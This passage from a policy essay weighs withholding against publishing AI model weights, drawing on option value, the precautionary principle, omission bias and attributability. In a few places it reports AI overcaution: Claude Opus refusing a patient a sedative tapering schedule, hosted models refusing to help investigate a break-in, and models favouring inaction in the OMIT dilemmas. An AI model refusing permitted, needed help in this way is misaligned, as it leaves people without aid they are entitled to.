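They also warn that waiting can be a mistake even though the chance to learn always has a positive value in their model. If the AI model had only a 10% chance of being dangerous, publishing at once would yield 10 units and waiting would yield 9. A developer that waited would gain 9 units from learning but lose 10 units of benefit in the first period. Traeger similarly separates the value of learning while one waits from the net value of waiting. Arrow and Fisher themselves thought that irreversibility reduced the benefits to be weighed against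 an action's costs, but did not rule the action out.

### When waiting does lasting damage too

Now suppose waiting also causes a lasting loss of 10 units, perhaps because hospitals sign long contracts for a closed model and rebuild their records systems around it. Publishing the weights a period later does not undo this loss. Waiting then yields 8 − 10 = −2, so publishing at once becomes the better choice.

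More generally, let b be the benefit of publication in each period, p the chance that the model is dangerous, H the harm if it is, and L the lasting loss from waiting. Waiting is better when

p(H − b) > b + L.

The left side is the net harm the developer expects to avoid by learning which kind of model it has. The right side is the benefit it gives up in the first period plus the lasting loss. With the original figures, the left side is 18, so waiting is better if the lasting loss is less than 8. The table changes one assumption at a time.

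| Change to the original example | Publish at once | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8 |
| Waiting causes a lasting loss of 10 | 0 | −2 |
| Waiting teaches nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The answer comes after half a period | 0 | 12 |
| Tests catch only four in five dangerous models | 0 | 4.4 |
| A rival publishes an equivalent model in the second period, whatever the tests show | 0 | −10 |
| The chance of danger is 10% | 10 | 9 |

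Sunstein found the same difficulty in climate policy, which he said involves "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, but nobody can recover the money spent on cutting emissions, and replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power may create lasting dangers. He still thought the damage from climate change justified the investment, based on the size of the losses on each side, since irreversibility alone did not distinguish them.

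In one sense every loss is irreversible, because time runs in only one direction. Sunstein's examples include an afternoon of tennis, which takes hours the player could have spent working, and the loss of a wisdom tooth, which is permanent but hardly calls for special precautions. The important questions are how serious a loss is and how hard it would be to reverse. Publishing a weak model cannot be undone, but it may harm nobody. A decision to withhold a model is easy to reverse, though some of its consequences may be permanent.

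Market power can usually be reversed, though with some difficulty. Brooks compared dependence on AI companies with dependence on search engines, cloud services and social media, where the leading companies have proved hard to dislodge. But the ranking of the leading AI companies has changed quickly since 2023, so one developer probably does little lasting damage by delaying a release for a few months. If every developer withheld its best models for years, customers might build so much around closed services that later releases would barely reduce their dependence.

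Political power is harder to take back, because the people who hold it may also control the courts, elections and police that others would need to remove them. If withholding made such entrenchment even slightly more likely, L could be very large. But this counts against waiting only to the extent that publishing the weights would prevent the entrenchment, and open models are a weak check on a government or laboratory with much stronger AI.

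Rivals can also remove the benefit of waiting. In the table, a developer that waits while a rival publishes anyway loses the first period's benefit and doesn't avoid the danger. If the rival publishes with probability q, waiting yields 8 − 18q, which is negative when q exceeds about 44%. For an American developer, q may well be that high while Chinese companies keep publishing strong models.

Waiting may still be worthwhile if defenders use the time. If their preparations cut the harm from a dangerous model from 100 units to less than 50, waiting would be better than publishing at once, even if the rival was certain to publish. The developer could also share its test results in the hope of changing the rival's plans. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 for safety testing, though it eventually published the model.

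### Does waiting teach anything?

The OECD notes that delay gains nothing if it cannot resolve the uncertainty. Delay may also gain nothing if it resolves only part of it. Suppose the developer's tests catch half of dangerous models and never flag a safe one. A model that passes still has an 11% chance of being dangerous, and publishing it in the second period would on average do slightly more harm than good. The developer would therefore keep withholding the model whatever the tests showed, and would gain nothing from running them.

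Fisher and Hanemann distinguish information that people can get while they wait from information that they can get only by acting. Biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without cutting the forest down, but an oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil under the seabed off California. The case for some action is stronger when only action produces the information.

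Testers can measure a model's dangerous skills and the strength of its safeguards before a developer releases the weights. They can't observe how many extra attacks criminals will carry out with their own copies, or how many flaws small companies will repair. People learn these things only after someone publishes the weights of a comparable model.

A developer can also learn from another developer's release. A company with a model about as capable as GLM-5.3 can watch what people do with GLM-5.3 without taking any risk itself. Only a developer whose model would be well ahead of every open one has no comparable release to learn from, and releasing that model could also do the most harm. Scott Alexander's advice in Astral Codex Ten to leave open models alone until a first small disaster relies heavily on this kind of learning, and the public would suffer the harm.

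How much people have to do to learn about the risks also matters. If a single well reveals most of what an oil company wants to know, the company has no reason to develop the whole field at once. A developer can't publish weights to only a small part of the internet, but it can release a smaller model or widen access in stages. These steps give incomplete evidence about the effects of a full release, because users who know that a company is watching may behave differently from people with private copies.

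Option value is sometimes too small to decide the matter. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions of value, such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world. In another study, however, of 158 people's willingness to pay for cleaner water in an Iowa lake, the cost of giving up the chance to learn more first came to over 75% of the average amount they would pay. A developer that cites option value therefore ought to specify what it expects to learn and by when. Otherwise it can use the same argument to justify each further delay while the lasting losses add up.

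### The precautionary principle and its critics

The precautionary principle in environmental law, which grew out of German policy in the 1970s, supports acting against possible harm before the evidence is complete. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration's version, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A stronger version, the Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity. Under a rule like that, a developer would have to withhold its model's weights until it had shown that releasing them was safe.

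Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that a strong precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all". When every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, the principle forbids them all. Sunstein thinks it appears to give guidance only because people look at some risks and overlook the wider effects of a precaution. Someone concerned mainly with attackers will use it to demand that developers withhold weights, while someone concerned mainly with dependence on closed models could use it to demand that companies prove those models will not leave hospitals without a tool they rely on or entrench a monopoly.

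Sunstein considers some precaution reasonable, including spending money to prevent an unlikely disaster and regulating without being certain of harm. But he criticizes people who treat precaution as a substitute for comparing risks.

Wiener also argued that when data are missing, regulators often choose default assumptions that probably overstate a danger, because they think it is better to be safe than sorry. This caution defeats itself if the resulting rule creates larger countervailing risks. Wiener compared such regulators to doctors who systematically overestimated how ill their patients were, prescribed bolder treatments and injured more people.

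Suppose the best estimates are that publishing a model would cause 40 units of harm and withholding it would cause 60. A cautious assessor doubles the figure for publishing to 80 and recommends withholding, which by the original estimates causes 20 more units of harm than publishing. Wiener mentioned the possible reply that assessors could be conservative about both kinds of risk. But doubling both figures gives 80 and 120, so publishing still ranks as less harmful.

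Defenders of precaution can answer by limiting the principle to catastrophic or irreversible harms. In 2008, Sunstein explored a version in which regulators pay a premium to avoid serious harms that are very hard to reverse. Such a principle does give guidance when only one option could lead to catastrophe. If a model might help someone start a pandemic, and customers can choose among several competing providers, the principle favours withholding, because the resulting harms, such as higher prices and occasional outages, would not be catastrophic.

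Some lasting concentrations of power also qualify. A permanent seizure of a state does, since it would be extremely serious and perhaps impossible to reverse, but a company's large market share does not, at least while competitors can still win its customers. If withholding makes such a seizure more likely while publishing makes a pandemic more likely, Sunstein's original objection applies to the narrower principle too, and choosing between withholding and publishing requires comparing the probabilities.

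But a precaution against one catastrophe doesn't always increase the risk of the other. In scenarios where someone seizes power, the main danger is exclusive access. A developer could end that by sharing its best model with several independent groups, without publishing weights that might help someone make a virus. The narrower principle supports structured access if these safeguards are credible, but fear of concentrated power becomes a stronger reason for release if the developer refuses them.

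Sunstein also gives irreversibility a second meaning, which no formula can capture. People who mourn an extinct species think they have lost something unique, which they don't value in the way they value money. Deaths from an attack and a people's loss of self-government may be similarly hard to measure in the same units. Sunstein stresses that what is lost in such cases is not infinitely valuable, so people still have to choose between these losses, but adding the losses together can hide what the choice involves.

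### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence remains unclear. The Wingspread Declaration would place it on the developer that wants to publish, while CFG would do so only for models above a danger threshold. Developers are well placed to provide evidence about misuse because they have the model and can run or pay for tests. But nobody can prove that a model will never contribute to a disaster, so a very demanding standard would amount to a ban. The developer may also know little about the defenders and customers who would lose from withholding, and would have no duty to find out.

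Brooks would place the burden of proof on the regulator. This protects small developers from having to disprove every fear, and makes it harder for officials to favour companies with closed models. But there is no direct evidence of harm from a model that nobody has published, so the rule can prevent a catastrophe only if regulators are allowed to rely on tests and on experience with comparable models.

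A better rule would require evidence from both sides in proportion to the stakes. Developers could publish a small translation model without proving anything. If a model would be the first open one able to guide someone through making a biological weapon, its developer would need strong evidence from outside testers that publishing it was safe. A government that wanted to keep all advanced models closed for years would also need strong evidence that the policy would keep dangerous abilities from attackers and that the resulting dependence would be tolerable.

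Regulators can use capability thresholds to decide when to ask for such evidence, but not to make the final decision. Wiener criticised Justice John Paul Stevens for writing, in a 1980 US Supreme Court case about benzene, that some risks are plainly acceptable and others plainly unacceptable. Wiener argued that the size of a risk never settles whether to accept it, because that depends on what society would have to sacrifice to avoid it. It may make sense to remove a small risk if the remedy is harmless, but to accept a large one if every remedy is worse.

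Under the proportional rule, someone has to judge the stakes before deciding how much evidence to require, so each side will be tempted to exaggerate the harms it fears to shift the burden of proof. Regulators could limit this by agreeing in advance on a short list of triggers, including signs of dangerous ability and signs of growing dependence, such as a fall in the number of independent developers.

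If the evidence is evenly balanced, withholding a model that may be far more dangerous than any open one is a sensible temporary default while informative tests are under way. Withholding is much harder to defend when an equivalent model is already public, because waiting prevents little misuse. An indefinite delay needs a separate argument, since the option value of waiting comes from being able to publish later.

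### A developer's choice and a government's ban

A developer normally needs nobody's permission to keep its own weights private, and it can do so without wanting the law to stop anyone else from publishing theirs. Anthropic, for example, keeps its weights private but in July joined Nvidia in opposing blanket bans on open-weight models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

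A legal prohibition needs further justification because it also binds developers who have examined the evidence and disagree, and the state enforces it with penalties. Brooks described proposals in Congress that would have made it a crime to upload or even download some open models. Such laws would apply to students and small businesses that pose no danger themselves. They also raise the free-speech concerns that Vagle wants any licensing system to address.

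Mistakes are also harder to correct under a government prohibition than when one company withholds a model. A competitor can publish a model similar to a safe one that a company wrongly withheld, but if a government wrongly forbids all such models, customers have to wait for the law to change, and companies that profit from the ban have a reason to defend it. The lasting loss L is therefore likely to be larger for a prohibition.

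The best argument for a law is that voluntary restraint fails if even one developer misjudges the danger. Suppose that five developers have equally dangerous models, and that each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking its model safe and publishing it. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%.

Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic member of a group can decide for everyone. A law that stopped all five developers would remove the danger. If two were abroad and outside its jurisdiction, the risk would still be 19%. The law would cut the risk by more than half, but developers and users at home would bear the whole burden.

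A government that proposes a ban therefore has to show that it can control something that affects the risk. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Downloading is unlikely to be one of them, since a criminal can ignore the penalty and copy the file from a server in another country. The government should also show that milder measures, such as mandatory testing or controls on dangerous biological materials, would not provide much the same protection.

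Laws that delay publication are easier to justify than laws that forbid it. If a developer must wait 60 days for outside testers to finish, the public loses 60 days of benefit but may learn something from the tests. The restriction should end automatically unless the government gives reasons that a court can review for extending it. If the developer must wait until it has proved the model safe, the delay may never end, and the government need not show that anyone is learning anything from it.

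## Why harms of withholding go uncounted: omission bias and attributability

A developer or government that delays a release seldom has to answer for the harm the delay causes. If a developer publishes a model's weights and a criminal uses them to break into a hospital, investigators may be able to identify the hospital, the model and the developer. If the developer withholds the weights instead, a criminal may break into another hospital through a flaw that its staff would have found with the model. The harm is just as great, but nobody is likely to connect it with the developer's decision.

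One explanation for this neglect is omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal harm from not acting. Someone with this bias may know about both hospitals and still blame the developer more for the first. But even an impartial judge would overlook the second hospital if nobody could trace the break-in to the decision to withhold the model. This is a problem of attributability, which is how readily people can trace a harm to a particular decision and decision-maker. Correcting it requires better evidence, although rephrasing the question may help with omission bias.

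### The original experiments

In 1990 the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would itself kill some children. Participants gave the highest death rate from the vaccine that they would accept. A parent who cared only about the child's survival would accept any rate below 10 in 10,000. Most people gave answers well below 9, according to Baron and Ritov's *Reference points and omission bias* (1994), and these reluctant participants accepted about 5 on average. Some would accept no risk from the vaccine. A developer as reluctant as these participants were on average would publish weights only if it expected publication to cause less than about half as much harm as withholding.

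The reluctance fell sharply when the researchers said the vaccine would kill only children who would otherwise have died of the flu. With model weights, the extra attacks that follow a release mostly harm people whom the release would not have protected, so if the bias applies to release decisions at all, it may be fairly strong.

In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) studied how people judge someone who means to do harm. In one story, a tennis player knows that an opponent is allergic to an ingredient in the club's salad dressing. The player either recommends the dressing or keeps quiet when the opponent orders it, and the opponent falls ill in both cases. Of 57 students, 37 thought the silence less immoral than the recommendation, and only one thought it worse. In another story, a witness to a car accident either lies to the police or tells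 them nothing, and an innocent driver pays a fine. This time 39 students thought the silence less immoral and none thought it worse.

Many of the students explained their answers by saying that the silent player had not really caused the illness. The bias was weaker when the story made clear that the character was about to act but then didn't need to. Among 35 people who saw the intentions as equal in at least one such story, 12 still judged the act more harshly than the omission.

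Another of their experiments is closer to a release decision, because nobody in it intends harm. An infection had a 20% chance of causing brain damage, and a treatment that removed this risk had a 15% chance of causing the same damage. In a second version, the researchers swapped the two figures. The 48 participants rated treating and doing nothing on a scale from −100 to 100, as if they were a doctor, a patient and a public health official. Across both versions, they rated doing nothing 16 points higher on average. The gap was largest for the official, at 23 points, though the differences between the roles could have been due to chance.

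Most participants nevertheless preferred the safer option. They rated the more dangerous inaction above the safer treatment in only 13% of comparisons, and made the opposite mistake in 2%. The bias affected their ratings far more often than it reversed their preferences. If developers behave similarly, omission bias might decide close cases but would rarely outweigh a large difference in harm.

### Doubts about the vaccine result

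Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, denied that the vaccine studies had shown any general reluctance to act. When the risks of the disease and the vaccine were balanced, a clear majority of both the 103 students and the 192 other adults they tested chose to vaccinate. In further experiments, they traced the apparent reluctance to flaws in how earlier researchers had measured it. Participants' choices depended more on how much they expected to regret a bad outcome than on any reluctance to act, and this expected regret led some to vaccinate and others to refuse. Few mentioned action or inaction when explaining their choices.

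The finding about moral judgment has held up better. Critics suspected that it arose only because the students in 1991 had compared the endings side by side. To test this, Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) gave each of 313 Americans only one ending to each story in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*. Participants still rated the harmful act as more immoral than the harmful omission, by a little under half a standard deviation. If the ratings followed bell curves, someone who read about the act would give a harsher rating than someone who read about the omission about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if people judged the two alike.

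Jamison and colleagues also found that participants expected the characters to regret silence slightly more than action, the reverse of the usual result in regret research. So regret, which Connolly and Reb considered the main influence on vaccination choices, doesn't always favour doing nothing.

These experiments give good evidence that people blame harmful acts more than harmful omissions, and weaker evidence that they choose inaction even when it is more dangerous. Developers and officials are more likely to be influenced by the blame they expect from others than by a dislike of acting.

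No published study appears to have measured omission bias in decisions about releasing AI models, so applying these experiments to developers is an inference. Researchers could test it by adapting the design that *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song et al., 2026) uses on language models. Each dilemma comes in two versions in which doing nothing leads to opposite outcomes. For model weights, one version would keep the weights private unless a committee voted to publish them, and the other would publish them unless the committee voted to stop. Someone who would do nothing in both cases prefers inaction itself. The eight models tested chose inaction in both versions of 6% to 55% of the dilemmas, but the dilemmas were picked for being contentious, and the results are weak evidence about people who run AI companies.

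The Friday version also describes some real developers. A company such as Moonshot, which regularly publishes its weights, may see publication as the default and a halt as the act that needs a reason. Ritov and Baron's *Status-quo and omission biases* separated a preference for inaction from a preference for keeping things as they are, using scenarios in which things would change unless someone intervened. People still preferred not to intervene. Omission bias could therefore favour release at a company with a regular release schedule.

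### Harms that nobody can trace

To trace a harm to a published model, investigators need a victim, evidence of which model the attacker used, and the name of its publisher. They may have all three after a cyberattack. But if a withheld model would have helped a laboratory find a cure a year sooner, nobody knows that the patients who died in that year were victims of the delay. Counting them requires estimating what researchers would have done with the weights. The same difficulty arises if the model would have helped someone find a software flaw before a criminal used it to break into a hospital's systems. The break-in also has more obvious causes than the decision to withhold the model, including the criminal, the company that wrote the software, and the hospital that failed to check it.

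A little arithmetic shows how much this can distort a comparison. Let R be the harm that release would cause and W the harm that withholding would cause. Suppose people can trace a fraction a of the first and a fraction b of the second. Someone who counts only traced harms will think withholding less harmful whenever

bW < aR, or W/R < a/b.

Suppose people can trace 80% of the harm from releasing model weights but only 10% of the harm from withholding them (both figures are invented). Withholding will then look less harmful until it causes eight times as much harm as release, even to people with no bias against acting.

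Poor attributability may also strengthen omission bias. In *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias*, Ritov and Baron (1995) found that people's judgments depend on what the decision-maker will learn about outcomes. In a scenario about production processes, people preferred changing the process to leaving it alone when the decision-maker did not know the outcome. They thought the change was worse when the decision-maker learned that the other option would have done even better. In a vaccination scenario, they tolerated less risk from the vaccine if the decision-maker would learn the result. A developer that publishes weights may learn of a terrible attack and can easily imagine having kept them private, while one that withholds them will probably never learn what defenders would have done with them.

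Some harms of withholding are easy to trace. Customers who lost Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 knew the date, the company and the government responsible. Staff at Hugging Face knew that hosted models had refused to help them investigate a break-in. If attributability explains what gets counted, we would expect assessors to neglect outages and cut-offs less than missed discoveries or a slow loss of political freedom. The available evidence fits this prediction, since it includes dated records of outages but hardly any estimates of missed discoveries.

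### Blame, lawsuits and headlines

People who expect blame for acting have a reason not to act. Sherman, Vallen and colleagues (2021) found that parents with a stronger omission bias gave vaccination a lower priority and trusted medical providers less. They linked this to parents' expectation of moral guilt if the vaccine caused a side effect. An official who permits a release might similarly imagine testifying to a legislature after an attack, but would find it much harder to imagine a hearing about a flaw that nobody found because the weights were withheld.

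A developer that releases weights also cannot assume that the public will blame only the criminal who misuses them. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which people judged who had caused a harm involving AI. They tended to hold the developer responsible, and adding a developer to the story reduced the responsibility they assigned to the human user. They judged the developer about equally whether it had ignored worrying safety test results for profit or had never run safety tests. People seem to condemn an omission when they think someone had a clear duty to act, but few people yet think that a developer has a duty to find out whom it harms by withholding weights.

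The law, too, often treats acts more severely than omissions. Baron and Ritov noted that American drug companies were liable for harm from compulsory vaccines, even well-made ones, but not for harm from failing to produce a vaccine. Many countries have no law against failing to rescue someone. Jurors might share this attitude. When Spranca and colleagues asked students what damages the tennis player should pay, 34 set a higher sum for the recommendation than for the silence, 14 set equal sums, and none did the reverse.

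Fear of lawsuits can also lead doctors to do too much. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) cites a survey of 824 Pennsylvania doctors in high-risk specialties, 93% of whom said they practised defensive medicine. One common form is ordering unnecessary tests, because courts punish doctors for missed tests but not for needless ones. Wiener likewise observed that doctors will treat too much if they are more likely to lose a lawsuit for failing to treat, and will hesitate to treat if they are more likely to lose one over side effects.

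Developers are more likely to be sued for publishing model weights than for withholding them. A company whose files a criminal has encrypted can document its loss. A company that never received the weights would have to prove that the developer owed it access and that its staff would have found and fixed the flaw before an attack. Lawmakers could make this imbalance much larger. The Digital Insider's *Are open foundation models more risky than closed ones?* argues that making open developers liable for harm done with their models would amount to banning open models. The legal threat may be modest for now, since NTIA listed a lack of clear accountability among the ways open models could cause harm.

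Press coverage probably adds to the imbalance, because reporters need an event to report. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* warns that a single major misuse could quickly turn public opinion against open weights. A flaw that goes undiscovered because weights are withheld gives reporters nothing to cover, so it could not have the opposite effect. But sudden cut-offs and long outages are also events, and the press widely covered those of 2026. Coverage therefore favours withholding only to the extent that the harms of withholding are hidden.

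### Why institutions overlook side effects

Wiener gave four reasons why institutions neglect countervailing risks even when nobody is careless. The first is that they divide responsibility. He compared government agencies to hospital specialists, one of whom may prescribe a drug without knowing that another has recorded an allergy to it. He cited a study of more than 30,000 patient records from over 50 New York hospitals, which found that medical care caused an injury in 3.7% of hospital stays. The reviewers attributed 72% of those injuries to something other than a doctor's error. Similarly, a government that assigns cyberattacks to a security agency, market power to a competition authority and hospital outages to a health ministry may have nobody who compares the harms, even if the staff of each are competent.

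The second reason is selective attention. Wiener quotes the policy scholar Howard Margolis, who says regulators assume a target risk is as bad as the flimsiest evidence could support, but accept a countervailing risk only when hard evidence proves it. This double standard would exclude most harms of withholding, because the evidence for them is indirect.

Gringras's experiment shows how a scoring system can also overlook the harm of withholding. He had six language models answer medical questions and scored both the harm in what they said and the harm in what they left out. In one case, a patient had ten days' supply of a sedative left and no doctor willing to prescribe more. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Claude Opus warned of the danger and suggested places to seek a prescription, but in all five answers it refused to give a schedule for reducing the dose. When the question came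 from a psychiatrist, it gave one. An evaluation that scored only the harm in what the models said would have recorded little harm from the refusals.

Evaluators can disagree about omissions even when they score them. A second AI judge found no harmful omission in 87% of the answers that the main evaluation had marked down for one. Gringras attributes the gap to the second judge's scoring rules, which treated a refusal as nearly harmless if it directed the patient to help. But the two doctors who checked a sample agreed with this judge at least about as well as with each other, so the main evaluation may also have been too strict. Either way, an assessment form that includes the harms of withholding will achieve little unless its designers define which harms count.

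Wiener's third reason is the influence of vocal interest groups. People who each have a little at stake seldom organise, and disadvantaged groups struggle to get a hearing. In the New York study, injuries were more common among the uninsured and in hospitals in poor minority neighbourhoods, even after the researchers adjusted for other differences. Small manufacturers and clinics left out of a programme for vetted defenders are in a similar position.

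But organised interests can also push for release, and the future victims of attacks have no lobby either. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, published by Tech Policy Press, attributes the exemption of open models from the White House's voluntary safety reviews partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new industry group, the Little Tech Association.

The last reason is that studying side effects takes time and money. Agencies specialise to save both, and each has little incentive to monitor how its decisions affect another agency's field. An AI developer can reuse a test of hacking skill for every new model, but to estimate how withholding weights affects hospitals, it would need data it doesn't have about organisations that aren't its customers.

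### Is it a bias at all?

People who judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions may be right. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether doing harm is worse than allowing it. Spranca and colleagues sided with Jonathan Bennett, Peter Singer and R. M. Hare, who held that the distinction has no moral importance in itself. They objected that defences of the distinction, including those by Frances Kamm and Bonnie Steinbock, rest on intuitions about particular cases, and that philosophers' intuitions may be biased too. Proponents of the distinction can reply that every moral theory rests on some intuitions. On their view, a person has a stronger claim not to be harmed than to be helped, so a developer that gives weapons to criminals wrongs the victims in a way that a developer that fails to help defenders does not.

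Even if that view is right, someone who thinks harm from acting is twice as bad as harm from not acting still needs to estimate both before applying the weight. Everyday reasons for judging omissions leniently are also weaker here. Spranca and colleagues pointed out that omissions often result from ignorance or thoughtlessness. A developer that holds meetings about whether to publish has considered the matter.

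It is also unclear which option counts as doing harm. A publisher of weights makes an attack easier for a criminal who then decides to carry it out, and many people regard that as less serious than attacking someone directly. Withholding can involve a great deal of action. A company that sells exclusive access may sue people who copy its model, forbid customers to use it for certain work and lobby for laws against open competitors. Cutting off a customer who depends on the model is plainly an act. A laboratory that just leaves an experimental model on its servers comes closer to merely refraining.

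Attributability can also favour release, because providers cannot see how people misuse downloaded copies. The Digital Insider notes that people have used open models to make vast numbers of sexual images of children and of adults who did not consent. The scale of the abuse is known, but a particular victim may never learn which model produced an image. If investigators could trace 5% of the harm from release and 10% of the harm from withholding, the distortion in the earlier formula would reverse, and release would look less harmful even if it caused almost twice as much harm.

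Rivalry also creates pressure to release models. OpenAI tested gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability, and Transformer reports that neither company presented comparable evaluations. A company that wants customers, or a government that wants the world to use its country's models, can overlook misuse as easily as a cautious official overlooks missed discoveries.

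Nobody knows whether these pressures lead developers to withhold too much or too little overall. Attributability is a better-supported explanation than omission bias, because we can observe directly that some harms leave records and others don't, while the evidence for omission bias comes from experiments on other subjects, such as vaccination. Attributability can also explain errors in either direction, depending on which harms leave records.

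### Keeping a record of decisions to withhold

The easiest correction is to require somebody to sign the decision to withhold. Commey's release memorandum, which lists the groups affected and the events that should reopen the decision, could serve as the record. It would also need a review date, after which the developer would have to renew the decision in writing. A developer that never published its weights would then have to defend a series of signed and dated decisions.

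Three months might be a suitable interval, since the best open model trailed the best closed one by about that much in December 2026. The reviewers would first check whether anyone had published an equivalent model in the meantime. If so, withholding would now prevent much less misuse. Developers that publish should keep similar records, including reports of misuse and of repaired flaws, and review them on the same schedule.

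The people who approve the decision could also consider it in reverse. A committee about to keep a model private would ask whether it would cancel a release that was already scheduled. If not, it may be withholding the model because that requires no action, rather than because it prefers the outcome. But this technique could overcorrect. Lee and colleagues found that prompting language models to consider moral principles before answering reduced their omission bias, but this reduction sometimes came with a shift towards acting in both versions of a question.

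A developer can count some of the discoveries missed by withholding a model, because it still has the model. Each quarter, its staff could collect the software flaws that attackers had exploited since the decision to withhold, then run the model, without hints, on the code as it stood on the day of that decision. They would also run it on sound code to measure false alarms. If the model found 30 of 100 exploited flaws, 30 would be a better starting point for the count than zero, though defenders with the weights would not have repaired all 30, and attackers with the weights might have exploited other flaws.

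Access programmes could provide stronger evidence. If 200 hospitals qualify for a programme with 100 places, the developer can allocate the places by lottery and compare the two groups a year later. If the hospitals with access repaired 300 serious flaws and the others repaired 200, the developer could estimate that the second group missed about 100, although nobody could identify which ones. Counting repaired flaws would work better than counting break-ins, which may be too rare to compare reliably between groups of this size. At a minimum, the developer should record whose requests for access it refused and what they wanted to do.

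Somebody also needs the authority to compare the results. Wiener proposed a "primary risk manager" for government, modelled on the family doctor who keeps track of what the specialists prescribe. American law has some precedents for requiring the comparison. President Clinton's 1993 order on regulatory review required agencies to assess the harm their own rules might do to health, safety and the environment. In 1996, Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency relax a drinking-water standard if the strictest one would increase other health risks. A law on model releases could require any agency that restricts them to make the same comparison.

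Making officials or developers legally liable for the harms of withholding would be riskier. Wiener considered letting people sue over "regulatory malpractice" but warned that it could deter worthwhile rules, because an agency, unlike a doctor, earns nothing when it protects people. A developer that could lose a lawsuit for keeping a dangerous model private might publish it to avoid liability. A confidential record that a regulator can inspect, with a public summary that omits dangerous details, would expose poor reasoning without giving developers that incentive to publish.
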